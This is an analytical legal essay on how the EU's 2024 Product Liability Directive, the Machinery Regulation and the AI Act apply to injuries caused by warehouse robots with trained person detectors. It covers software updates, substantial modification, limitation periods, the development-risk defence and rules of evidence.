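A manufacturer has control under Article 4(5) when it supplies a component, an update or a modification, or consents to someone else doing so. It also has control if it is able to supply software updates, itself or through a third party. Under Recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to an add-on just because it made the connection technically possible, recommended certain brands or failed to prohibit it.

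Under the "able to supply" rule, Version A remains in its manufacturer's control if it can receive software over a network, even though its model never changes. The directive sets no end date for this control. On a literal reading, announcing the end of support does not by itself end it, because the manufacturer may still be able to send an update.

Under Article 7(2)(e), the relevant date for judging a defect is the date of sale or, if the manufacturer keeps control of the product after that, the date when its control ends. The article gives no date for a robot that is still under its manufacturer's control when it injures someone, though the day of the accident seems sensible. Izquierdo Grau cites Wagner's (2023) view that the later date should apply only to software. This is fair to manufacturers, because a software update can improve a robot's detector but cannot lengthen its bumper.

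Under Article 7(3), releasing a better model does not by itself make the previous one defective. The worker would need other evidence of a defect, such as test results showing that the old model missed far too many people.

### Why "the defect arose later" often fails

Article 11(2) removes the defence that a defect probably did not exist at the time of sale if the defect has one of four causes within the manufacturer's control:

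| Cause of the defect | Example with the robot |
|---|---|
| A connected digital service | The live map wrongly shows an aisle as empty |
| Software, including updates | A retrained model detects fewer crouching people |
| A missing update needed for safety | New lamps weaken detection, and the manufacturer never sends a correction |
| A substantial modification | The manufacturer later adds an arm that can reach across the aisle |

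The exceptions remove a defence but do not prove a defect. If a worker walks into a stationary robot, an update the day before does not by itself give her a claim.

The directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates, but a manufacturer that stops supplying them bears the risk of defects that an update would have prevented. Recital 51 gives the example of cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but Article 11(2)(c), which is the binding text, covers any update "necessary to maintain safety". The rule should therefore also cover a detector that has become unreliable under new lamps.

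If the manufacturer sends the update and the warehouse company does not install it, whether the manufacturer has a defence depends on when the defect arose. For a vulnerability that emerged after sale, the manufacturer can rely on recital 51, which treats an owner's failure to install an update as beyond the manufacturer's control. But if the robot failed to detect crouching people from the first day, the manufacturer never had that defence. The warehouse company's failure also does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the worker, because Article 13 allows no reduction for the contributions of third parties. Only her own fault, or that of someone for whom she is responsible, can reduce it.

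These rules cover Version C even if it never connects to a network. The manufacturer built the learning function and so consented to the modifications it produces. Recital 50 expressly includes machine-learning algorithms among the software for which manufacturers remain liable after sale. As a separate defence, a manufacturer can still try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect.

### Substantial modification in three laws

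The directive, the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act each define a substantial modification differently.

| | Product Liability Directive | Machinery Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Whatever product safety law treats as substantial. If that law sets no threshold, an unforeseen change in performance, purpose or type that alters or increases the risk | An unplanned change that creates a hazard or increases a risk, and so requires certain new protective measures | An unplanned change that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose |
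| Changes planned before sale | Usually not substantial | Not substantial | Not substantial if the initial conformity assessment covered them |
| Continuous learning | Can be substantial, under recital 40 | No special rule | Not substantial if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them |
| Main consequence | A new ten-year period and, outside the original manufacturer's control, a new manufacturer | A new conformity assessment | A new conformity assessment |

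For the warehouse robot, the directive adopts the European Union's Machinery Regulation's narrow test for a substantial change. An unplanned change that makes the robot more dangerous is substantial only if it requires added guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. Suppose someone loads a badly trained camera model. If the robot now needs a laser scanner connected to its safety controls, the change is substantial. If a properly trained model would be enough, the change probably falls outside the definition because the robot needs no added guard or device, however many people it now fails to detect. The definition covers digital changes, but the measures it lists suit presses and cranes better than software.

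The AI Act's test has not governed machinery since the July 2026 amendments, but it still matters for products such as recruitment software. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a Brussels think tank paper in a series supported by Apple, Microsoft and others, gives the example of a retailer that bought a system to rank job applicants. If the retailer's staff reconfigure it to evaluate existing employees for promotion and add an analysis of video recordings, the change is likely to be substantial. If they only retrain it on the last twelve months of applications, it is less clear whether the change is substantial, even though it may affect how well the system performs for different groups.

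CERRE also notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first conformity assessment. A broad one covers more later changes and so avoids new assessments. Machinery manufacturers have the same incentive, but a robot manufacturer that plans for many kinds of retraining also becomes responsible for the results under liability law, because it has consented to them.

None of the three definitions deals well with products that affect one another. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses the estimate to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. A planned update improves the first system, but nobody has validated the second on the new scores, and it may perform worse even though it has not been changed. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. The liability directive can still help an injured patient,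 because Article 7 takes account of the foreseeable effects of other products used with the product.

The directive's rules on substantial modification conflict when a product keeps learning after sale. Under recital 40, an AI system can substantially modify a product by learning. But the directive adopts the Machinery Regulation's test, which excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned, and the manufacturer of a learning robot planned for it to learn. Both rules can apply only if some learned changes fall outside what the manufacturer foresaw or planned. If the manufacturer of Version C planned for shorter routes and the robot has learned to ignore people, that change may be unplanned and therefore substantial. A manufacturer that planned carelessly could then face a longer period of liability than one that foresaw the danger and sold the robot anyway.

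### When the ten years start again

Under Article 17, the ten-year period for claims restarts when someone supplies a substantially modified product or puts it into service. If an update or learning causes the substantial modification, the period restarts on the day the modification happens, according to Recital 40. Updates that do not substantially modify the product leave the original period running.

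This can produce harsh results for Version B. Suppose a robot goes on sale on 1 March 2027 and receives a planned update in January 2037. In April 2037 the new model fails to detect a worker, and the robot injures her. Her claim against the manufacturer had already expired on 1 March, although the model was only three months old. If the accident had happened in February, she would have had only weeks to start proceedings, instead of the usual three years.

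Her lawyer might argue that software is itself a product, so the new model has its own ten-year period. Recital 58 makes this difficult because it provides that ordinary updates should not affect the period for the original product, and the argument would leave that statement with little effect. But the recital does not expressly exclude a separate period for the update, so a court would have to decide.

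Izquierdo Grau considers a fixed ten-year period a poor fit for products that keep changing. He argues that it would hardly apply to damage from continuous learning, because the AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life. But Article 17 contains no exception for such damage, and a duty to manage risk does not determine when a right to compensation ends. He reports that the European Law Institute had proposed an exception, under which the period would not have applied to damage from machine learning unless the manufacturer could prove that the defect was already present at sale. The EU did not adopt it. Izquierdo Grau concedes that ten years may be long enough in practice, because technology becomes obsolete quickly. That is more plausible for a phone than for an industrial robot whose owner can keep replacing its software.

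### The same injury with four robots

Suppose the robot goes on sale on 1 March 2027. Three years later a worker crouches to pick up a label, the robot fails to stop, and it breaks her leg. A fourth robot, Version D, runs a camera model that the warehouse company itself has retrained.

With Version A, the weakness was present from the first day, so the manufacturer can't argue that it arose later. Crouching is foreseeable in a warehouse, and a fixed model that often fails to detect crouching workers does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. If the manufacturer bought the detector from another company, that company is liable too. It is harder for the worker to prove that the model was weak and that this caused the accident.

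In Version B, an update in early 2030 made the robot worse at detecting crouching people. The manufacturer can prove that the robot was safe when it went on sale, but this doesn't exempt the manufacturer from liability, because it supplied the software that introduced the defect. Regular retraining was planned, so the update is not a substantial modification, and the worker's right still expires on 1 March 2037.

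With Version C, hurried staff taught the robot to ignore crouching people. Their marks do not reduce what the manufacturer owes, because the staff are third parties and it was foreseeable that they would mark too many stops. The manufacturer might have a partial defence if the injured worker had herself dismissed many stops, since a court could reduce her compensation if it found her negligent. But dismissing stops under time pressure, on a screen the manufacturer provided for that purpose, would be weak evidence of negligence.

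In Version D, who is liable depends on the manufacturer's part in the retraining. If the manufacturer sells a retraining tool and explains how to use it, it has consented to the modification and planned for it, so it remains liable for a bad model even though the warehouse company chose the images. A careful manufacturer would therefore have the tool test each new model and reject any that detected fewer people than the previous one.

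If the warehouse company instead bypasses a software lock to install its model, and the robot then needs a laser scanner to be safe, the modification is substantial and outside the manufacturer's control. Under Article 8(2), the company counts as the manufacturer if it then sells the robot or "puts it into service". The directive defines putting into service as the first use of a product that nobody has yet placed on the market, which hardly fits a robot that has been working for three years. Recitals 39 and 40 offer a solution by treating the modified robot as a new product that enters service when the modification happens. The AI Act avoids the problem by requiring a new assessment even if the current user keeps the system, as myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* shows.

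The worker would then be suing her own employer. Some countries, including Germany, cover injuries at work through statutory accident insurance and largely bar such claims. The directive forbids national law from excluding the liability it creates, so a court might have to decide which rule prevails. The warehouse company could also avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part its change did not affect, such as the brakes. The original manufacturer would then be liable.

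An unauthorised model can be dangerous without being a substantial change, if training the model better would have been enough to make it safe. This is the worst case for the worker, because the warehouse company has not become the manufacturer, and the original manufacturer can argue that the defect arose later, from software it neither supplied nor authorised. Her best reply is that the robot was defective from the start because it accepted an untested model. She can cite the Machinery Regulation, which requires manufacturers to protect safety software against corruption. If that fails, she has no claim under the directive and must rely on workplace insurance or on national rules about fault.

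### National laws in December 2026

A state that had not finished its national law on 5 December 2026 was not yet late, because the deadline was four days away. Delay would mainly harm claimants. A directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private company, so in a country without a new law the worker would have to sue under the old national rules. Courts would interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as their wording allowed, and she might be able to claim from the state any compensation she lost because of the delay. Even laws passed on time will differ on some points that the directive leaves to governments, including how to calculate compensation and whether an injured person's relatives can claim.

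## The defence that a defect could not have been discovered

A manufacturer that cannot argue that a defect arose later may still have the development-risk defence if it can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. The defence appeals to makers of trained models, who often learn of a failure only when it happens. But it is hard to apply to them because a court must decide what counts as knowing about a failure that nobody has yet seen.

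### From the 1985 directive to the new one

*Analysis of the Economic Impact of the Development Risk Clause*, a 2004 study for the European Commission by Alaimo, Alessi and colleagues, traces the defence to a dispute over the first draft of the law in 1975. That draft met strong opposition because it made manufacturers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered. As a compromise, the 1985 directive included the defence but let each member state leave it out. The standard example of a development risk is thalidomide, a drug that pregnant women took for morning sickness and that caused severe malformations in their children.

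Under Article 7(e) of the 1985 directive, the defence depended only on knowledge at the time the producer put the product into circulation. Article 11(1)(e) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) keeps the defence but also refers to knowledge while the product is under the manufacturer's control, which can last for years after sale if the manufacturer can send updates.

The article joins the two times with "or", but the better reading is that the defect must have remained undiscoverable for as long as the manufacturer kept control. A manufacturer could argue that it needs to prove only that the defect was undiscoverable on the day of sale. That would make the reference to the later time pointless, because knowledge normally grows, and a defect that was still undiscoverable later would almost always have been undiscoverable on the day of sale too. Recital 52 of the European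 Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) supports the better reading because it mentions only the control period, although recital 59 repeats the "or".

Neither text sets a cut-off date for scientific knowledge when the product is still under the manufacturer's control at the time the case reaches court. On a literal reading, a scientific paper published after the accident could defeat the defence. The sensible limit is the day of the accident, because nobody could have used a later paper to prevent the injury.

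Article 11(2), which contains the special rule on software, removes only the defence that the defect arose after sale. A manufacturer that sends out a bad camera model can still try to prove that nobody could have discovered what was wrong with it. Product Law Perspective, a law-firm blog, misread the new rules in August 2026 when it told companies that they could not use this defence for defects in software within their control.

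### What member states may choose

Article 18 lets governments keep any exclusion of the defence already in their law, provided they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also create new exclusions, but only for specific categories of products, and only if the exclusion serves a public interest and goes no further than necessary. A government that wants a new exclusion must send the Commission the proposed text and its reasons, then wait six months unless the Commission gives its opinion sooner.

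The most detailed comparison of national choices is old. Alaimo and colleagues described the position under the 1985 directive in the 15 countries that were then members:

| Country | Products for which manufacturers could not use the defence |
|---|---|
| Finland, Luxembourg | All products |
| Spain | Medicines, including blood products, and food |
| France | Products derived from the human body |
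| Germany | Medicines, under a separate drug law |
| The other ten countries | None |

If these choices still held, the warehouse robot's manufacturer could not use the defence in Finland or Luxembourg but could use it in the other 13 countries. Moving the factory would not help, because the rules that apply are normally those of the market where the manufacturer sells the product. As of 5 December 2026, governments had four days left to notify the exclusions they wished to keep.

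A government worried about learned behaviour could propose removing the defence for mobile robots that rely on trained detectors to avoid people, for example, but it could not newly abolish the defence for every product. If it notified the Commission of the proposal on 9 December 2026, it might have to wait until June 2027.

France once withdrew the defence from producers that discovered a defect within ten years of sale and failed to take steps such as a recall. In 2002 the European Court of Justice ruled that a state could remove the defence but could not change its conditions. The court also ruled more broadly that countries could not protect consumers better than the directive did, which White (2017), in *Directive 85/374/EEC concerning liability for defective products*, describes as a backward step for consumer protection. The new directive achieves part of what France wanted, because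 a manufacturer that still controls a product can no longer ignore what people have learned since the sale.

### Whose knowledge counts

The leading judgment on the defence is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). The British law implementing the 1985 directive made the defence depend on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The Commission argued that this wording turned strict liability into liability for negligence, because a producer could escape liability by showing that it had taken its industry's usual precautions.

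The Court held that the defence depends on the objective state of knowledge, including the most advanced knowledge in any field. The producer's actual knowledge and the usual practices of its industry are irrelevant. But such advanced knowledge counts only if it was accessible when the product went into circulation. The Commission nevertheless lost the case, because it had not shown that British courts would apply their law inconsistently with this test.

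For the robot, research on self-driving cars or security cameras therefore counts if it describes a weakness that warehouse detectors share. A small manufacturer cannot excuse itself by saying it employs no researchers.

The main limit on this demanding test is that the knowledge must have been accessible. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, gave the example of an academic in Manchuria who publishes a discovery in a local Chinese-language journal that doesn't circulate outside the region. He thought it unreasonable to hold a European manufacturer liable for not knowing about it. This exception is now much narrower in practice, because a manufacturer can find a Chinese paper online and have software translate it within seconds. The number of papers is a greater obstacle than their language, but the failures of person detectors are an obvious topic for a robot maker to search.

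Unpublished research is harder to classify. Alaimo and colleagues report that English courts treated research kept inside one company's laboratory as inaccessible. A rival's secret test results would therefore not count against the robot's manufacturer. The manufacturer's own secret results should count, even though the defence does not depend on what the manufacturer actually knew. If its engineers found the defect with available methods, the defect was evidently discoverable in the existing state of knowledge.

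Scholars have disagreed about how far a manufacturer must go in looking for defects. According to Alaimo and colleagues, Taschner (1986) would refuse the defence whenever the tools and methods for finding the defect existed. Others thought this too strict and cited thalidomide. Researchers could have tested the drug on pregnant animals before it was sold, but nobody thought to do so, and only some species would have shown the effect. This disagreement matters for the robot because anyone can place a dummy in front of a camera in any posture they think of.

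### Known hazards that nobody can find in the individual product

Courts have had the most difficulty with known hazards that nobody can detect in a particular item. Alaimo and colleagues summarise one such case, which Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided in 1995. A nine-year-old girl had fetched two bottles of mineral water from her parents' cellar and put them down to close the door. As she was about to pick them up again, one exploded. Splinters entered her left eye and reduced its sight to 60%.

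The court held that the bottler could not use the defence, because it covers only dangers in a product's design that nobody could have recognised, not faults in individual units. Bottlers had long known that a hairline crack could make a bottle of carbonated water explode, so it did not matter whether an inspection could have found this particular crack.

In 2009 the same court considered a question of design after a car's side airbags inflated without a collision and injured the driver. It held that the defence depends on whether anyone could have recognised the general risk of the chosen design, rather than the specific fault that caused the accident.

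The fullest discussion is in the English Queen's Bench Division's judgment in *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001). The case concerned 114 people who had contracted hepatitis C from transfusions or blood products since March 1988. Doctors had known since at least the 1970s that some donated blood carried the infection, though at first they could not identify the virus. The approved text of the judgment, *A & Others v National Blood Authority & Others* (2001), puts the share of infected blood in the United Kingdom at 1% to 3%. For much of the period in question, no test could identify the infected bags.

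The blood authorities argued that the public could not reasonably expect the impossible. They also pointed out that they had to supply blood to hospitals. They said that even if the blood was defective, the defence should protect them because nobody could have found the infection in a particular bag.

Mr Justice Burton rejected both arguments. Patients were entitled to expect clean blood, since nobody had warned them of the risk, and it was irrelevant that the authorities could not avoid it. The defence ceased to apply once the existence of the problem was known from accessible information. He thought it inconsistent with the purpose of the law for a producer to keep supplying a product with a known risk and not be responsible for the injuries simply because it could not tell which items were dangerous.

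He added that an isolated faulty item could still qualify for the defence if nobody yet knew of the problem that caused it. In case he was wrong about the law, he also made alternative findings, including that the infection became discoverable in individual donations from 1 March 1990. This suggests that the authorities might have escaped liability for some earlier infections if the legal test had been whether the infection was discoverable in each bag.

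An Amsterdam court had reached the opposite result in 1999. A patient had contracted HIV from donated blood, although the supplier had carried out the two required tests. A third, experimental test might have helped, but the equipment for it was not yet available. The court accepted the defence. It reasoned partly that the small chance of transmission through a transfusion was not general knowledge, and it also considered how vital transfusions are.

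That reasoning is hard to accept as a statement about HIV in general, since the supplier tested for the virus because donors might carry it. It makes more sense as a finding about the small risk left after two negative tests. Burton referred to the Dutch decision in his judgment but still held that the defence is unavailable when the risk is known.

The English approach makes economic sense. A supplier that knows 1% of its products are dangerous can estimate the number of injuries and include their cost in its price or insurance, even if it can't tell which products will cause them. It can't do this for an entirely unknown hazard. But neither the English nor the Dutch decision binds courts elsewhere in the EU. The Court of Justice left disputes about whether knowledge was accessible to national courts, which may refer questions to it.

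### How specific the knowledge must be

Suppose a worker kneels to clean a low shelf and puts her head inside it. The robot's detector finds people who stand or crouch in the open, but it does not recognise her, and the robot breaks her leg. Nobody has previously reported detectors failing in this situation.

The manufacturer would argue that it could not have discovered this failure, because posture, clothing and lighting can combine in countless ways. Suppose the manufacturer ran 30,000 trial encounters without a miss, and people put their heads inside shelves in one encounter in 100,000. The chance that none of the trials included this posture is about exp(−0.3), or 74%, so a careful manufacturer could easily have failed to see the problem.

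The worker would reply that everyone knows trained detectors sometimes miss people, so her injury came from a known hazard, like the infection in the blood. The manufacturer's inability to predict the posture would then matter no more than the authorities' inability to identify the infected bags. She could add that doctors knew of the infection before they could identify the virus, and the English judge still rejected the defence. By the same reasoning, she could argue, the defence should fail here even if nobody knows why the model misses people.

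Her argument is too broad if the known hazard is merely that AI can behave unexpectedly. Doctors in the 1950s knew that drugs could have unexpected side effects, yet thalidomide is still the standard example of a development risk. Such general knowledge would also deny the defence to the manufacturer of any trained model. The EU expressly considered machine learning when it wrote the directive, yet it kept the defence without an exception for it. Article 18 would have little purpose for such products if a court could reject the defence just because AI is unpredictable.

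The manufacturer's argument is too narrow if it requires prior knowledge of this particular combination of posture, model and lighting. Every accident is unique if described in enough detail, so that standard would end strict liability for trained models. The trial figures show that random testing could miss the failure, which might help the manufacturer against a charge of carelessness, but they don't show that the defect was undiscoverable. A test using a dummy with its head in a shelf would have revealed it at once.

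A court could take a workable position between these two by asking whether accessible knowledge described the hazard precisely enough for someone to test for it or guard against it. The robot's failure meets that test. Engineers know that detectors have difficulty with people who are partly hidden and with postures that are rare in the training images, and anyone who watches a warehouse for a day will see workers reaching into shelves. A laser scanner near the floor would also have detected her legs, even if the camera system failed to recognise her posture. The manufacturer should therefore lose the defence even if no one had published a report of this exact failure.

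Simulation weakens any objection by the manufacturer that the number of possible tests is unlimited. Twenty each of postures, kinds of clothing, lighting conditions, camera angles and degrees of concealment give 3.2 million combinations, and a computer that checks ten simulated images a second can check them all in less than four days. The objection is stronger for kinds of variation that nobody has thought to simulate.

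Suppose a new safety jacket has a printed pattern that makes its wearer invisible to the detector, and no researcher has ever reported such an effect. No accessible knowledge would have led anyone to test the jacket, so the defence should protect the machine's manufacturer. This case is the closest equivalent to thalidomide. Once researchers have shown that patterns can hide people from detectors, another manufacturer could not plead that nobody had tried this particular jacket.

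The defence is also of limited use because it matters only if the robot is defective. If the public must accept that a good detector misses a very small number of people, a robot that causes an injury within that limit may not be defective, and its manufacturer doesn't need the defence. Otherwise, a manufacturer that has measured its detector's error rate can hardly say that nobody knew about the misses.

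### Before and after a published paper

Some courts may nevertheless require knowledge of the specific failure, in which case the date of discovery matters. Suppose that in June 2029 researchers publish a paper showing that detectors of this type fail to detect people whose heads are inside shelving. The table shows when the manufacturer could still try to prove the defence under this narrower approach.

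| Robot | Accident in May 2029 | Accident in September 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Version A, sold in 2027 and impossible to update | Possible | Possible, because only knowledge on the day of sale counts |
| Version A or B, sold in 2027, with updates available | Possible | Not possible |
| Version A, sold in July 2029 | Not yet sold | Not possible |

The paper rules out the defence even if the researchers tested a different company's detector. The defence requires that no one could have discovered the defect, and an engineer who had read the paper could have checked the robot in an afternoon. The robot's design is older than the paper, but this doesn't matter because the test applies at the time each unit reached the market.

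The first two rows of the table show that once the paper appears, a manufacturer loses the defence if it can update its robots but keeps it if it cannot. This is fair to the extent that only a manufacturer able to update its robots can send a correction. But it also creates an awkward incentive, because manufacturers gain a legal advantage from making robots whose faults are harder to repair.

An accident on the day after publication would be a difficult case. The Advocate General's approach requires a realistic opportunity for information to circulate, so a court could allow a short time for the paper to become known. Under the directive, the defence ends once the defect is discoverable, even if training a better model will take three months. In the meantime, the manufacturer can protect people by slowing the robots down or telling customers to stop using them near low shelves.

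Version C keeps learning on site. Suppose one robot has learned from the marks of hurried staff to ignore people who reach into shelves, while every other unit still detects them. Izquierdo Grau notes that learning after deployment can make it difficult or impossible to trace how a system reached its result. The manufacturer would argue that no published research could have described the behaviour of one robot in one warehouse.

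The defence depends on the state of scientific knowledge, so the manufacturer's ignorance of what its own robot had learned would not be enough. Engineers know that feedback from users can teach a model to ignore things it should detect, and a weekly test with a dummy could have shown that this had happened. The manufacturer would have a better case if the learning procedure itself had an effect that no researcher had yet observed in any system.

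### How often manufacturers use the defence

Published cases on the defence are rare. Alaimo and colleagues found only a handful in which it played a part, well over a decade after the 1985 directive came into force. White counted nine preliminary rulings by the Court of Justice that directly concerned the whole directive, of which the defence is only one clause. She also cites an estimate by German and Dutch insurers that 90% of product liability claims are settled.

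These figures have several possible explanations. In the 2004 study, interviewees suggested that lawyers did not know the defence well, that undiscoverable defects were uncommon, and that injured people often relied on other national laws instead. They also suggested that companies settled cases confidentially to protect their reputations. Others thought the defence discouraged people from suing. If so, it affects many more people than appear in court records, but nobody has been able to count them.

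The new directive should improve the evidence a little. Member states must publish final judgments of their appeal and supreme courts, and the Commission must collect them in a public database, but settlements will still go unreported. By 9 December 2030, the Commission must also evaluate the directive, including the availability of product liability insurance.

### Who should bear unknown risks

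Supporters of the defence say that innovation would suffer without it. Alaimo and colleagues agreed and recommended keeping it. They expected that removing it would encourage small improvements and better production methods but reduce basic research, product variety and radical innovation. A company that cannot estimate the risk of a new product might prefer to keep selling the old one.

The evidence for this is thin, as the study partly acknowledges. Much of it comes from interviews and questionnaires, and companies have an interest in predicting that more liability would harm innovation. The study cites statistical research by Viscusi, which found that liability tends to increase product innovation except when liability is very high. Finland excluded the defence altogether and still ranked well above the European average on most measures of innovation in 2002. That comparison is not decisive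 either, because Finnish companies sold many of their products in countries that allowed the defence.

The evidence from insurance is similarly mixed. The study found that companies exporting to Finland and Luxembourg almost never bought special cover for those markets. Product liability insurance in Europe cost between about 0.02% of sales for low-risk goods and 0.5% for high-risk ones, or €10 to €250 for a €50,000 robot. Even doubling the higher figure would hardly stop anyone from buying the robot.

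The main worry is a rare defect that injures many people, and average premiums do not reflect that risk. Insurers have no past losses from which to estimate how likely such a defect is, and the damages may exceed everything the company owns. The study concluded that insurers might refuse to cover development risks at any price in the industries where those risks matter most.

A shared camera model creates a risk of this kind, because one flaw affects every robot that runs it. But a collision is visible immediately, whereas many women had taken thalidomide before doctors recognised the harm, and stopping the drug could not undo it. After the first serious accident, the manufacturer can investigate, warn its customers and perhaps update the whole fleet within days. If it does, this limits the total loss and should make the risk easier to insure.

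Consumer organisations have argued that it is unfair to make injured people bear the cost of scientific progress. A manufacturer can spread that cost across all its customers by including it in the price, which an injured worker can't do. Social insurance already pays many injured workers for lost income, but Alaimo and colleagues found that such schemes generally did not compensate for pain and suffering. Where social insurance has paid, the defence partly determines whether the manufacturer or the insurer bears the loss, because the new directive allows an insurer that has taken over the worker's rights to claim against the manufacturer.

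The defence may also discourage safety research. If a company looks for unknown weaknesses and finds one, it can no longer say that the weakness was undiscoverable. The 2004 study therefore discussed a compromise under which a company would lose the defence if it had recklessly put a product on the market or had failed to do reasonable research into its risks. This would reward testing, but courts would have to judge how much research was reasonable, and strict liability aims to avoid that kind of inquiry into conduct.

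Compensation funds are an alternative that leaves the defence in place. German pharmaceutical insurers set up a pool in 1978. At the time of the study, a drug company's own insurer paid the first €10 million of a claim and the pool could raise the total to €120 million. The new directive permits governments to use such schemes when nobody is liable, preferably without public money. A fund paid for by robot manufacturers could compensate the worker in the patterned jacket, whose injury nobody could have foreseen. It would be a poor solution for the worker at the shelf, because the manufacturer could have protected her with a scanner, and competitors that had fitted one would bear part of the cost.

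## Proving a defect, and what a safety certificate counts for in court

A manufacturer needs a defence only if the injured person first makes out a case. Under strict liability, the worker with the broken leg doesn't have to prove carelessness, but Article 10 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive still requires her to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between the two. She can prove the damage with X-rays, but she knows only that the robot didn't stop, and the defect lies in a model she has never seen.

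The directive gives the claimant a right to evidence and several presumptions in the claimant's favour. It leaves national law to set the standard of proof, which is how sure a court must be before it accepts a fact.

### When a court can order disclosure

Under Article 9, a claimant can demand the manufacturer's evidence once she has sued and presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. This threshold must be well below proof, because a claimant who could already prove her case would not need the manufacturer's evidence. A medical report and a colleague's statement that the robot never slowed down would probably be enough, but a general complaint that AI is unreliable would not.

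The manufacturer must then disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal. The worker might ask for its tests with crouching people, complaints from other warehouses and the robot's records of the accident. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep a machine's technical documentation for at least ten years after sale, which matches the ordinary ten-year limit on claims. Recital 42 of the directive also covers documents the manufacturer must create by compiling what it holds, such as a list of every stop the robot made in one aisle during the previous month. If the material is hard to follow, the court can order the manufacturer to present it in an understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate.

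Disclosure must be limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The worker probably couldn't obtain every training image, but she might obtain those that show crouching people. Trade secrets do not prevent disclosure, though a court can restrict who sees the documents, let the manufacturer black out parts of them, or limit attendance at hearings. The manufacturer also has a right to the worker's evidence if it shows it needs that evidence to answer her claim.

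Article 9 applies only between the parties to the case. National law determines whether a court can order anyone else to hand over evidence, whether a claimant can get evidence before suing, and what the penalties are for refusing. The rules on third parties matter in a workplace because the employer normally holds the video footage, the accident report and the robot.

### The presumptions, and how a manufacturer rebuts them

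If the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the robot was defective, though the manufacturer can still rebut this with other proof. Version A never changes, so the manufacturer could let an expert test another robot running the same model. Version C keeps learning on site, so no other robot has its model, and a manufacturer that withholds or loses that model may have no other proof to offer.

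A court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the damage she suffered. A robot that can learn to ignore people, with no other safeguard, breaches section 1.2.1 of Annex III to the Machinery Regulation, which is meant to prevent accidents such as the one that broke her legs. A missing address on the robot's nameplate also breaches the Regulation, but it would not trigger the presumption because the address requirement is not meant to protect against such injuries.

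That section also provides that errors in control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, so a claimant could cite it after almost any collision. The manufacturer would answer that its detector came as close to this objective as the state of the art allowed, which is enough under Annex III. It is unclear which side has to prove that, but the burden seems to be the claimant's, because she must "demonstrate" the breach and a robot that does as well as the state of the art allows is not in breach. She could use disclosure to find out which safeguards the manufacturer considered and rejected.

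A claimant needs no technical evidence about the model if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances. The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes. A robot that drives into someone standing in a well-lit, empty aisle is a similar case, though the manufacturer could rebut the presumption of a defect with video showing that the person jumped into the aisle too late for any robot to stop. Hitting someone crouched behind a pallet probably isn't an obvious malfunction, because even a good detector might have missed the person.

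Once the claimant has established a defect, by proof or presumption, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. Under recital 47, the court judges what is typical mainly from similar cases. A detector that misses people would typically lead to collisions, not strained backs. The manufacturer can reply that the accident would have happened even without the defect. At 1.5 metres per second, the warehouse robot needs 1.05 metres to stop, including the distance it travels while reacting. If the worker stepped out half a metre in front of it, a robot with perfect detection would still have hit her at about 1.3 metres per second.

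The broadest presumption applies when proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, especially because of technical or scientific complexity. The claimant then has to show only that the defect, the causal link or both are likely. Recital 48 names machine learning as a source of complexity and exempts the claimant from explaining the AI system's characteristics or how they make proof harder. The manufacturer may dispute both the difficulty and the likelihood.

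The directive gives no figure for "likely", but the word must mean less than the high degree of probability that national laws often require. The presumption may change little in countries where courts already require claimants to show only that a defect is more likely than not.

Suppose that one in a hundred models on the market has a serious weakness and misses one crouching person in 50, while the rest miss one in 10,000. The robot's records show that it did not detect the worker. A weak model is 200 times as likely to produce such a miss, so the odds that this model is weak rise from 1:99 to about 2:1, a probability of 67%. That is probably enough where the standard of proof is "likely", but not where it is a high degree of probability.

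If the manufacturer then proves that its model detected a crouching dummy in all 300 trials, the probability falls to about 0.5%, because a weak model would pass them all about once in 430 attempts. Such tests are therefore a strong rebuttal, but they must resemble the accident, since 300 trials with people standing up would be little evidence of how well the model detects someone crouching.

The presumption can make a manufacturer pay when a defect in its product probably did not cause the injury. If there is a 60% chance of a defect and, given a defect, a 60% chance that it caused the injury, the chance that a defect caused the injury is 36%. Manufacturers can fairly call that harsh. The justification in recital 48 is that they have expert knowledge and better information, so they are better placed to produce evidence that would lower either probability.

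### What conformity with safety law proves

A breach of safety law can establish a defect, but a machine that complies with the law can still be defective, because the public may be entitled to expect more safety than the law requires. Compliance still helps the manufacturer, because it can show the judge the tests and risk assessments in its technical file.

The court must take a recall into account, but under recital 34 a recall does not by itself create a presumption of defect. If it did, a manufacturer might hesitate to recall a suspect robot for fear of weakening its position in lawsuits.

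Harmonised standards are voluntary, so departing from one does not breach a mandatory requirement. Following one makes it harder for the claimant to prove a breach of the requirements it covers, but does not decide whether the product is defective. The Court of Justice took a similar approach to contract law in *James Elliott* (2016), where an Irish builder had sued its supplier over crushed stone after a building cracked. The Court held that the presumption attached to a harmonised standard did not bind the Irish courts when they decided under sales law whether the stone was fit for its purpose. *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* (Verbruggen and van Leeuwen) places the case in a trend towards bringing private standards under the principles of EU law. Product liability also has its own test, so a judge would probably treat a standard as evidence of good practice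 and then ask what the public could expect.

A notified body's certificate shows that the body examined a specimen, a set of documents and one version of the model. That is useful evidence about Version A. It is much weaker evidence about Version B, which receives retrained models from its maker, if the body never examined the model running on the day of the accident. For Version C, it is mainly evidence about the fixed limits on learning. A court should therefore check which tests the body carried out, and whether any involved people crouching.

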